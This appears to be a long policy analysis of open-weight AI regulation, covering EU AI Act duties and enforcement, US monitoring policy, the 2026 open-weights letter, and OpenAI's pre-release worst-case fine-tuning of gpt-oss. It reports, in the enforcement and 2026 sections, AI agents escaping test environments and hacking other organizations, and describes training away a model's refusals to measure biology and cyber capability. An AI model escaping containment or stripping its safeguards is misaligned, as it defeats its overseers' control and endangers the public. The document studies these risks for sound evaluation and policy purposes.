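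Although Meta refused to sign the Code, it must still show in some other way that it complies with the law. The Commission warned in the guidelines that companies outside the Code could expect more requests for information. Signing therefore gives a company some predictability, which matters more to one with large legal exposure in Europe than to one that only posts weights from abroad.

### Three models and their duties

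Suppose three developers outside the EU each released a model in 2026, after the duties had begun. Which duties apply to each developer depends on its model's training compute, estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens.

The first model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on 4 trillion tokens, which took about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Its developer releases it under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and sells nothing connected with it. If the developer had stopped at 2 trillion tokens, training would have taken 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, and the developer would probably have had no duties as a provider of a general-purpose model.

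The second model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, using 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Anyone can download it, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission, a condition that Meta has used for Llama. Only a handful of companies are that large, but the developer loses the whole exemption because of this clause.

The third has 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, or 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, under a licence as permissive as the first one's.

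| Duty | 7 billion parameters, permissive licence | 70 billion, licence restricts some users | 400 billion, permissive licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy and public training summary | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cooperation with the authorities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technical documentation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Information for companies building on the model | No | Yes | Yes |
| Representative in the EU | No | Yes | Yes |
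| Notification to the Commission | No | No | Yes |
| Evaluation and adversarial testing | No | No | Yes |
| Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks | No | No | Yes |
| Serious-incident reports | No | No | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | No | No | Yes, for the weights until publication |

The second developer could avoid three duties by dropping its user clause, although this wouldn't make its model any safer. The third developer can't change its position by changing its licence. It could try to persuade the Commission that its model is an exception, but that would be hard to argue for a model close to the frontier whose safeguards users can remove.

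Below the threshold, the Act does not require providers to test a model for dangerous capabilities unless the Commission designates it. A developer could release a 70-billion-parameter model that is unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities and be required only to produce documents.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Just before enforcement began, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus, Regulation 2026/1744, which entered into force on 27 July 2026. The changes mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems. National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness* describes the core requirements as unchanged, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists the model duties as applying from August 2025. But the amendments gave the AI Office wider oversight of certain systems built on general-purpose models, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026).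 This could affect an open-weight developer that also runs a chatbot, but it would not change the developer's duties for the weights.

The Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model for evaluation and order corrective measures. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). But it has few people to do this work, and the AI Office's evaluation unit had only 36 staff during the preparations for enforcement (Stan, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, 2026). The advocacy group Pour Demain thinks supervision of general-purpose models will need at least 160 people by 2030, a figure also cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

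The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, so he was in a position to know. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August, so the date of 29 August given in Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* can't be right.

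Accounts also differ on how many companies received which questions. The Commission announced on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Euractiv and Mondaq both link the figure of 30 to copyright alone. Virkkunen later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received safety questions and about 20 companies received copyright questions, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Her numbers add up to roughly the Commission's total, so Euractiv and Mondaq may have applied that total to the copyright group.

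The Commission has not published a list of recipients. Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and some Chinese companies were among them. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the recipients are in the United States, Europe and Asia.

The copyright questions went to companies that had not published a training summary and had not taken part in informal talks. Many open-weight developers meet at least the first condition. AIAL's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, a survey by a research group in Dublin, found a published summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. It names DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi among the Chinese companies that had recently released models. An open-source licence doesn't exempt any of them from publishing a summary, although the grace period may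 cover their older models.

Judging by Virkkunen's description, the Commission seems to have written its safety questions with hosted models in mind. It asked how companies stop humans or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor use after release. A developer that has published its weights can fully answer only the questions about outside evaluators and safety advice.

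After companies replied to the first round of questions, the Commission sent more to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November, asking how many times their agents had escaped test environments and which incidents had affected Europe. Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission had learned of some from the press, partly because the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. If developers can miss incidents involving models on their own machines, the AI Office can hardly expect complete incident reports about downloaded ones.

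Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter in which Pour Demain, two other organizations and several researchers asked EU leaders to use their full powers, up to fines and removal from the market. They also asked the EU to verify companies' own figures on compute and test results. As of early December, the only reported enforcement steps against model providers were requests for information. Virkkunen said investigations were possible.

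The Commission's Joint Research Centre was evaluating Chinese open-weight models on its own secure computers, without having negotiated special access with their developers, according to LB.ua's *У Європі дослідники з кібербезпеки тестують китайські моделі штучного інтелекту* (2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency was also trying several. The Research Centre described its work as a scientific comparison rather than enforcement, but it shows one way in which open weights make a regulator's job easier, since officials have to ask the provider for access before they can test a closed model.

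### What a recall could achieve

On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to publicly link a possible recall to particular incidents. Regnier was answering a question about OpenAI's agents, which ran on models that OpenAI hosted.

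The Commission can first ask for information and then evaluate the model. Article 93 then lets it require the provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall the model, or it can accept binding commitments from the provider instead. The Act defines a recall only for AI systems, as a measure to have a system returned to its provider, taken out of service or disabled. The meaning is clear enough for a hosted model, because the provider can switch off access for European customers within hours.

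A recall order could still reduce a model's use after its weights are published. The developer could delete its download page, stop offering the model through its own service, ask platforms such as Hugging Face to remove their copies, and warn the companies it knows are using the model. A bank or hospital would probably stop using it to avoid having to defend a system built on a recalled model, and cloud companies would have good reason to drop it too. These steps are worth taking if most of the harm comes from careless use, for example when ordinary products rely on a model that gives dangerous medical advice.

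A recall order would do little against someone who already has the file and wants to misuse it. The order binds only the provider, and it doesn't cover copies outside the EU or modified versions whose makers never became providers under the one-third rule. A popular model released on purpose would spread at least as fast as the leaked LLaMA did, and announcing that it was dangerous enough to recall might well lead more people to download it.

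Fines don't solve this problem either, although the risk of one could make a developer with European revenue more careful before release. A company with no revenue or office in Europe has less to fear, even if the law formally applies to it.

The legislators recognised part of the difficulty in Recital 112, which calls early notification especially important for models that a developer plans to release as open-source, because compliance measures may be harder to carry out after release. Developers usually know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold, so the AI Office could have weeks or months to question them. But the Act does not require the AI Office's approval for a release, and it is less clear whether Article 93 would let the Commission stop a model that is not yet on the market. Developers do not have to notify the AI Office of a model below the threshold, so it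 may first learn of the model when it is publicly released.

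## The United States: monitoring open weights instead of restricting them

In October 2023, while the EU was negotiating binding duties, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that asked the Department of Commerce to study open weights and recommend a policy. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for public comments and received 332. In July 2024, NTIA published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, which advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time" and to watch for evidence that would justify restrictions later.

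The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one with at least tens of billions of parameters that was very good, or could easily become very good, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons or automating the search for software flaws. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards, which makes sense for weights that anyone can modify. The size threshold worked less well. Meta's Llama 3 8B was too small to meet it but beat Llama 2 70B, which did meet it, on a number of benchmarks. NTIA acknowledged the problem and suggested using size and training compute only as a first filter.

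### Which risks counted

NTIA based its advice on marginal risk. A risk counted only if it met three conditions:

1. Publishing the weights makes the risk greater than it would be if the model stayed closed.
2. The risk is greater than the risk from other technologies, such as search engines, or from smaller AI models.
3. Future open models would add to the risk from open models that people can already download.

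Suppose a new open model can find a certain kind of flaw in hospital software. The first condition fails if criminals could get the same help from a hosted model, the second fails if an ordinary scanning program finds the flaw just as easily, and the third fails if last year's open models can find it.

NTIA found little evidence that could settle these questions. It judged that no current model, open or closed, offered more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than information already on the internet. It called the marginal risk of cyberattacks unclear, partly because attackers already had free tools. The agency concluded that the evidence did not justify restrictions but did not rule out a future need for them.

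NTIA also recognised a weakness in relying on evidence. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so they might find proof that a model is dangerous only after its release. NTIA nevertheless opposed a ban because it would stop some of the research needed to understand the risks. A ban might also drive investment abroad, and it would do little if other countries kept publishing similar models. Some commenters argued that the constitutional right to free speech protects the publication of weights.

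### The monitoring NTIA wanted

NTIA recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and act when the risks substantially outweigh the benefits. The evidence would include tests of leading closed models, because open models tend to reach the same capabilities months or years later. NTIA called this delay the "policymaking runway". A government that finds a dangerous capability in a closed model can use the delay to restrict open releases or prepare defences.

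In an appendix, NTIA showed how this might work for a weapon that someone could build with a model's help. Officials would ask how much training the person needed and how easily they could buy the materials. If someone with a master's degree could build it from materials sold without legal restrictions, officials would consider restricting either the models or the materials. If it took a doctorate, they would consider restricting only the materials. These thresholds were only illustrative, but the example is still more specific about which evidence should lead to which response than anything in the European drafts.

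The plan depended on staff and expertise that the government lacked. NTIA wrote that the United States could not yet monitor many of the risks or respond to them effectively.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. This also ended a requirement that developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP report their safety tests to the government. The AI Safety Institute, which NTIA had expected to test leading models, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. In July, the administration's AI Action Plan encouraged developers to release open-weight models.

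The renamed centre continued some of the testing, and in September 2025 it published an evaluation that found DeepSeek's models less capable and less secure than leading American ones. The evaluation could help a company choose a model, but it came after DeepSeek had published the weights. Occasional evaluations like this also lack the central part of NTIA's plan, a list of risks with a threshold and a prepared response for each.

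### Six steps for judging a threat

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) worked out the marginal-risk approach in more detail a few months before NTIA reported. Its 25 authors included employees of Meta, GitHub and Hugging Face, companies with an interest in open models, and Alex Engler, who had criticized the Council's drafts in 2022. The framework consists of six questions to answer about each threat. The table gives the paper's answers for the use of AI to find software vulnerabilities, as of early 2024.

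| Step | Question | Answer for finding software vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources? | Lone hackers, small groups or states would search software for flaws to exploit |
| 2. Existing risk | How serious is the threat without open models? | Already serious, since an attacker needs one flaw, a defender has to deal with all of them, and automated tools are common |
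| 3. Existing defences | What protects people now? | Layers of security, rewards for reporting flaws, and defenders who run the same tools first |
| 4. Marginal risk | What do open models add? | No known case of malicious users succeeding with one |
| 5. New defences | How easily can defenders adapt? | Fairly easily, because language models also help them test software and analyse malware |
| 6. Assumptions | What has to remain true? | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and better models do not greatly favour attackers |

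Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. Under the fourth step, they also questioned how much safer a closed model would be. Its operator can watch for misuse but may be unable to tell a criminal's request from a security team's, as Hugging Face found in July 2026. A filter that blocks both kinds of request still makes attacks harder, but it also hinders defenders.

The conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions in the sixth step. The absence of known attacks is evidence about the models of early 2024, few of which could help a skilled hacker much. It is much weaker evidence about a later model that finds flaws faster than companies can repair them. For such a model, the answers to the fourth and fifth questions could change even if the rest of the table stayed the same.

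The framework does not always favour open release. The same paper found a considerable marginal risk from sexualized images of real people made without their consent. Users had fine-tuned open image models to depict particular people, the models could run on a laptop, and there were already victims. Many image models were too small to meet the definition in Biden's order, so a rule based on it would have missed some of the best-documented harm.

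The authors also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They did not take this as proof that the risks were small. They also did not present the framework as a complete way to decide on a release, because it does not weigh benefits against risks or cover unforeseen dangers.

### How small risks add up

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns about a build-up of risk, which could quickly become serious. Suppose a regulator approves any release that raises the risk of a serious cyberattack by no more than 10 per cent from its level just before the release. If twelve developers each release a model that raises the risk by the full 10 per cent, the risk grows by a factor of 1.1^12, or about 3.1. The regulator would have approved every release, although it would presumably have refused a single model that tripled the risk.

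The regulator could instead measure every release against the risk in a fixed year. If the limit were 50 per cent above that level, four releases that each raised the risk by 10 per cent would be acceptable, since 1.1^4 is about 1.46. A fifth would raise the risk to about 1.61 times the starting level and exceed the limit.

Real releases may not add up this way. If five models can all find the same flaws, the fifth gives attackers almost nothing new, and defenders may have improved in the meantime. The calculation applies only when each model extends what an attacker can do. This is a reason to test models, because a developer's claim that similar ones already exist may be wrong.

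A fixed baseline also raises a question of fairness, since the fifth developer would be refused a release that adds no more risk than the first developer's did. But NTIA's third condition, used alone, sets no limit on total risk. The agency warned that the existence of unsafe models does not make it wise to release another. Marginal risk is a good measure of how much risk a government could prevent by stopping one release, but the government also has to track total risk to decide whether the overall danger is acceptable.

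### The open letter of July 2026

In July 2026, the Chinese developer Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, which set off a dispute in Washington over open weights. According to PPC Land, some Trump administration officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies published an open letter against restricting open weights, available as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026).

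Reports give different numbers of signatories because companies kept joining. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he doesn't want open AI models banned* mentions an initial group of 25 companies, and PPC Land counted 77 organizations a few days later. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) gave 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft reported more than 270 the next day. Google and OpenAI were among the later signatories.

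The signatories repeated the usual arguments about access and competition, and added that open weights keep customers from depending on one supplier. They conceded that a developer cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they thought that defenders needed models as capable as the attackers', and that closed models could also fail in ways outsiders would not notice. They asked the government to pay for computing and shared datasets, and to avoid "premature restrictions".

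They also wanted protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". This would guard against rules based on speculation, but it is a poor standard for deciding whether to publish weights, because a model's first serious harm may come only after its release. In the letter, they supported testing and evaluation in general terms but did not say whether developers should have to test a model before publishing it.

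### Anthropic's refusal

Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Critics accused it of wanting to ban open-weight models to protect its own products. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in an Anthropic post on 27 July that the company was not advocating a ban on open-weight models as a category. He considered them a public good as long as they had no dangerous capabilities.

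Amodei agreed with the signatories about access and customer control, and partly about competition. He disagreed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wrote that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years even in the best case. Software companies can sometimes release a fix within days, so a result that holds for cybersecurity may not hold for biology. Kapoor and colleagues had similarly insisted on analyzing each threat separately.

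Instead of a ban, he proposed that the government keep powerful chips away from authoritarian states, stop "industrial-scale distillation", and require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. TechRadar reported that American officials accused Moonshot of using it to copy Anthropic's Fable 5, and that Moonshot denied this. The open letter's signatories defended distillation as a common technique and wanted the law to target only unlawful copying.

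Only the testing requirement directly addresses the danger of publishing a particular model. Controls on chips and distillation might slow some Chinese developers, but a company that complied with both could still release weights that help someone make a weapon. The testing proposal does not specify what happens if a model fails. If the government can then block its publication, the policy amounts to a ban on that model, though this is much narrower than a ban on open weights.

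Both sides had money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent them computers. Start-ups save money by using the models. The head of a group representing nearly 200 start-ups called a ban an "existential threat" in an interview cited by ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). Google and OpenAI had less obvious reasons to sign, because they earn most of their AI income from closed models. But both also release open models, and the letter did not commit them to releasing more.

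Anthropic sells access to closed models, and Axios noted that it was preparing to go public at a valuation that could reach a trillion dollars. Cheap models of similar quality could push down its prices. Controls on chips and distillation would mainly hurt its competitors, although mandatory tests would apply to Anthropic too. Even Amazon, its largest investor, had signed the letter, according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026). These interests are a good reason to check each side's factual claims, but they do not establish whether attackers have the advantage over defenders in biology.

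### What the White House decided to test

In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government testing of the most advanced models. White House officials explained the details to AI companies in a private meeting on 4 August. Bloomberg's report on the meeting, carried in The Straits Times as *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, emphasized that Chinese open-weight models would be exempt from testing, while The Wall Street Journal emphasized the exemption for American ones.

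The two reports are compatible. Ramkumar (2026) reported in the Journal article *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the framework asked for tests only of closed American models with state-of-the-art abilities in cybersecurity and hacking. Open models therefore fell outside it wherever their developers were based. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relays American reporting, adds that officials might still review an exempt open model if its capabilities improved sharply.

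Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and the White House had not published the framework. NDTV Profit's *China's Open-Weight Models Will Be Spared US Safety Tests* reported that White House spokespeople had no immediate comment. According to UDN's *美AI新框架！「開放權重模型」免安全測試 陸企模型也適用*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that officials had described the rules to a few companies but not to the public. The evidence for the exemption is strong enough to take seriously, but its exact terms are uncertain.

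The exemption for Chinese models probably matters less than the headlines suggested. Moonshot could have declined a voluntary test, and American officials can download its weights once they are public. The exemption for American models is a greater loss, because companies such as Nvidia and Meta might well have agreed to testing before release. Executives told Ramkumar that skipping the voluntary review would be risky, and OpenAI delayed its newest models while officials finished the framework.

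The government therefore reviews models whose developers can still restrict them, but not models that nobody can recall. NTIA's idea of a runway partly justifies this choice. If closed American models reach dangerous capabilities first, testing them gives some warning of what open models will soon be able to do. The warning is useful only if the government shares it with the people who fix software and then checks whether new open models have caught up.

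The administration rejected binding rules more generally. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said a regulatory regime would harm the industry and be "obsolete 48 hours after" officials finished writing it. He also said the administration wanted to support American open-source AI.

It is less clear what Congress would do. Mint reports that a Senate proposal had raised fears that the government could shut down open-weight models it considered a risk to public safety or the economy. Mint does not identify the bill, and its report gives too little detail to judge the bill's scope or chances of passing. The known federal policy in August 2026 was therefore the voluntary framework, which did not require developers to test an open-weight model before publishing it.

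### Waiting in 2024 and in 2026

NTIA had good reasons to advise waiting in 2024. It had no clear evidence that open models gave attackers much extra help, and it expected closed models to show dangerous capabilities first. Its advice was a reasonable answer to the problem of regulating early, provided the government used the time to monitor open models.

By the second half of 2026, the warning signs NTIA had described were visible in closed models. In April, Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was good at finding software vulnerabilities and strictly limited access to it. OpenAI and Anthropic later disclosed that some of their models had escaped test environments and hacked other organizations. These incidents undermine the assumption that better models would leave the balance between attackers and defenders roughly unchanged, and open models now trail the best closed ones by months.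 However, the incidents don't show that open weights caused comparable harm.

A ban had meanwhile become less useful. The main publishers of open weights that NTIA named in 2024 were mostly American or European, but by July 2026 Axios described the field as dominated by China. An American ban on publishing weights would leave Chinese models such as Kimi K3 online. A ban on using Chinese models would mostly affect law-abiding companies and their security teams, such as Hugging Face's, while criminals could ignore it. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that American rules penalizing open weights would hand leadership in open models to other countries.

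The changes since 2024 therefore strengthen the case for testing open models more than for prohibiting them. The government could ask American developers for access before they publish a model's weights, as it already does for some closed models. It could test Chinese models as soon as their weights appear and warn software companies about what it finds. NTIA proposed waiting so that the government could gather this kind of evidence, and leaving open models out of the testing makes it harder for the government to judge when to stop waiting.

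## gpt-oss: testing the worst case before release

The American testing framework does not cover open-weight models, and the EU's AI Act requires capability tests only for models that pose systemic risk. So in most cases the developer decides whether anyone tests for dangerous capabilities before release. OpenAI ran such tests in 2025 on gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two language models whose weights it published on 5 August.

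Developers of open models had mostly reported how often their models refused unsafe requests. Those rates describe the model as released, before anyone modifies it. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that attackers could fine-tune away the refusals or train the model directly for harm.

Testing only the released version of a model can be misleading. On one of OpenAI's biology tests, which covers the stages of creating a biological threat, human experts score about 20 per cent. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained away the refusals and added biology training, the model scored above the experts.

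A worst-case evaluation measures this second kind of result. The developer attacks its own model before release, then tests the resulting model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for gpt-oss.

### How OpenAI played the attacker

The researchers imagined a skilled team with good training software, its own collection of harmful data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. This team could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch, but it could do a lot of further training on a finished one.

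OpenAI first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, with no loss of ability on general benchmarks. OpenAI then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology, with access to a web browser, and another in cybersecurity, using practice hacking challenges. It released neither version. OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, also tracks whether a model could speed up AI research itself. The researchers did no special training for that risk because they thought that gpt-oss was far from dangerous there and that a little fine-tuning would not change this.

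They compared the results with one closed model, OpenAI's o3, and three open ones: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. For biology, they used a version of o3 without refusals to represent the most an attacker could get from a closed model by jailbreaking it or splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts.

### Biology: close to o3, mixed against experts

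| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against the open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers on creating a biological threat | About 20% | Lower | No clear difference |
| Practical know-how that is hard to find in print | 80% | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab procedures (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Lower | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
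| Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% | Lower | Clearly better than all three |

The fine-tuned model beat the experts only on the first test, but the gap on practical know-how was small. The 80 per cent in the table is the experts' score when their most popular answer counts, and every model tested beat the 63 per cent that marks a strong individual expert. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts the best models within five points of the expert estimate. It also puts gpt-oss 1.2 points behind OpenAI's closed model, whereas Wallace and colleagues, who tested a near-final version, had it one point ahead. Differences this small mean little.

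SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, supplied four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 on them, and three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. The researchers checked whether this reduction had helped by comparing gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model trained without it. After anti-refusal training, the two performed similarly in biology, as they did on general benchmarks, so halving the data evidently did not make gpt-oss ignorant of biology.

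### Cybersecurity: little gain from further training

The cybersecurity tests included capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. OpenAI trained the model on 264 of these and kept the professional-level ones for testing. The extra training improved the score by less than the margin of error, and the final score was three points below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, no model completed an attack without hints.

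The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures were general, such as using tools badly or giving up on a promising approach too early, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively in those areas.

An attacker can also simply try again. Wallace and colleagues estimated how often the model would solve a professional challenge at least once in *k* attempts:

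*success rate = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))*

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and *α* accounts for a model's tendency to repeat its mistakes. If *α* were 0.5, 100 attempts would be equivalent to only 10 independent ones. The researchers fitted the formula to the test results and estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to reach 75 per cent. That might be practical for someone privately searching published code for flaws, but hundreds of failed attacks on a live system would probably attract attention.

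These findings date from mid-2025, before models like Anthropic's Mythos, so a developer releasing a stronger open model would have to run the tests again.

### The two comparisons behind the release

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a fixed threshold and with the open models people could already download.

The threshold was the "High" capability level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating a known biological threat than they could otherwise get. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that even the fine-tuned versions fell short of High in both areas. Much of the argument relied on a comparison with o3, which OpenAI had already placed below High and which generally outscored fine-tuned gpt-oss. But the threshold was no longer far off. In July 2025, less than three weeks before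 releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had treated another closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models to assess its marginal risk. It decided that gpt-oss would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology, because another open model already scored at or near its level on most tests. On TroubleshootingBench, however, even the version of gpt-oss without extra training beat the other open models. Wallace and colleagues therefore concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability. They called the marginal risk small but warned that the measurements were noisy.

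OpenAI did not fine-tune the competing models, and it tested them without browsers in its own biology evaluations. This unequal treatment probably made gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was, so it doesn't undermine the conclusion. A more serious omission is the cost of running each model. gpt-oss-120b uses only 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters for each token and fits on a single high-end graphics processor, while Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters. If two models score the same but one needs far less hardware, more people can misuse that one. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how easy each model is to run or fine-tune.

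In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that combining a fixed limit with a relative one was the right rule, provided that OpenAI would have stopped the release if the results had been different. The published results don't show whether it would have, because both comparisons favoured release.

### What the outside reviewers could check

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review its method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers had marked as urgent.

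The most useful changes concerned ProtocolQA. METR (2025) explains that o3 had beaten the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. An error in that test could therefore have changed the whole assessment. An earlier version had overestimated the models' scores, so OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version. It also added training data on faulty lab procedures and built TroubleshootingBench from procedures that scientists had used themselves and that were not available online.

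OpenAI gave reasons for rejecting three urgent recommendations:

- One reviewer wanted every test rerun with software that generates several answers and picks the best. OpenAI had tried this in part and expected little more from it.
- Another recommendation was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI replied that it provided a safety signal no other test did.
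- OpenAI also declined to calculate a combined score for open and closed models that would account for refusals. It said closed models rarely refused these mostly harmless questions anyway.

These answers are reasonable, but OpenAI's reply about the High threshold was less satisfactory. METR asked for clear criteria, including which expert scores a model would have to exceed. OpenAI first described its decision as holistic, then said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It did not disclose the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them in advance. METR counted this recommendation as only partly addressed.

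The review was also narrow. Recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over what METR said publicly about the review. METR says its conclusions did not change, but at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published study.

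Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI made the decision without external oversight. Outside reviewers did improve the tests, but the objection is right about the decision itself. OpenAI ran the tests, set the pass mark, kept it private and judged whether its own model had passed, while it had a commercial interest in the release. This doesn't show that the judgement was wrong, but it does mean that a government or a competitor could not repeat it from what OpenAI published.

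### What later attackers might add

Calling this test the "worst case" is ambitious, because it ran for a limited period with the methods of 2025, and the weights will still be available when attackers have better methods.

OpenAI's main defence is that it attacked the model with its most effective training methods, which few outsiders could match. In cybersecurity, it also tried several alternatives to its main approach, and none added more than four percentage points. In biology, having many copies of the model vote on the answers did not improve the scores. These checks make it less likely that an ordinary attacker would find a large hidden capability soon after release.

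The gpt-oss tests reveal less about attackers with different resources. Wallace and colleagues note that they used simple tools and a fairly small set of training data, which included no real cases of previously unknown software flaws. They add that an attacker might gain more by restoring the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out. They also did not consider, for example, a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for legitimate reasons and then publishes the result. METR notes that its review excluded this case too. Casper and colleagues want tests to cover other ways of changing a model, such as editing its weights directly or removing parts of it.

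Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt was mostly satisfied with the biology tests but saw about a 25 per cent chance that people would later judge the model to have been High. Greenblatt still thought the release made the world safer on balance. This is one second-hand estimate, but it shows that someone can think the study is good and still be unsure of its conclusion.

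A developer could allow for this uncertainty by requiring a wide margin below the threshold. It could also repeat the attack on the published model every few months. The developer could not recall the weights, but it could use the results to warn vaccine makers or software companies and to inform the next release. Greater caution before release also delays research and useful products, even when the model turns out to be harmless.

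### The rising baseline

OpenAI first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and SecureBio found that fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out during the study, and OpenAI found them competitive with fine-tuned gpt-oss in biology. The marginal risk of gpt-oss therefore fell, although the model itself was no safer.

After its release, gpt-oss became part of the baseline. Mowshowitz objected that "that process can then repeat", and Özcan and colleagues also criticize the baseline as a moving target. However, Mowshowitz accepts that once equally capable models are public, withholding another prevents little harm.

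Wallace and colleagues warn that small steps can add up, so developers must also consider absolute risk. OpenAI's High threshold is supposed to limit that risk. Suppose a future model reaches High after three other open models have already done so. The marginal comparison would then support releasing it, even though reaching the fixed threshold counts against release. The threshold protects against a rising baseline only if it takes precedence in such cases and is not moved. Because the criteria are unpublished, outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI has moved it. The threshold also does not bind other developers.

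The baseline has kept rising. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Its index measures general capability rather than danger, but a developer that only had to match existing open models in 2026 could publish a model much more capable than gpt-oss.

### Few developers have followed

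According to Özcan and colleagues, hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed appeared after its release. OpenAI had expected this, and their appearance confirms that testing only the shipped model would have been a mistake. DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability within weeks, without comparable evaluations.

In March 2026, Casper and colleagues still knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. They warn that without such tests, developers have an incentive to add superficial safeguards that look good in evaluations. A developer may have run tests it did not publish, but outsiders cannot rely on them.

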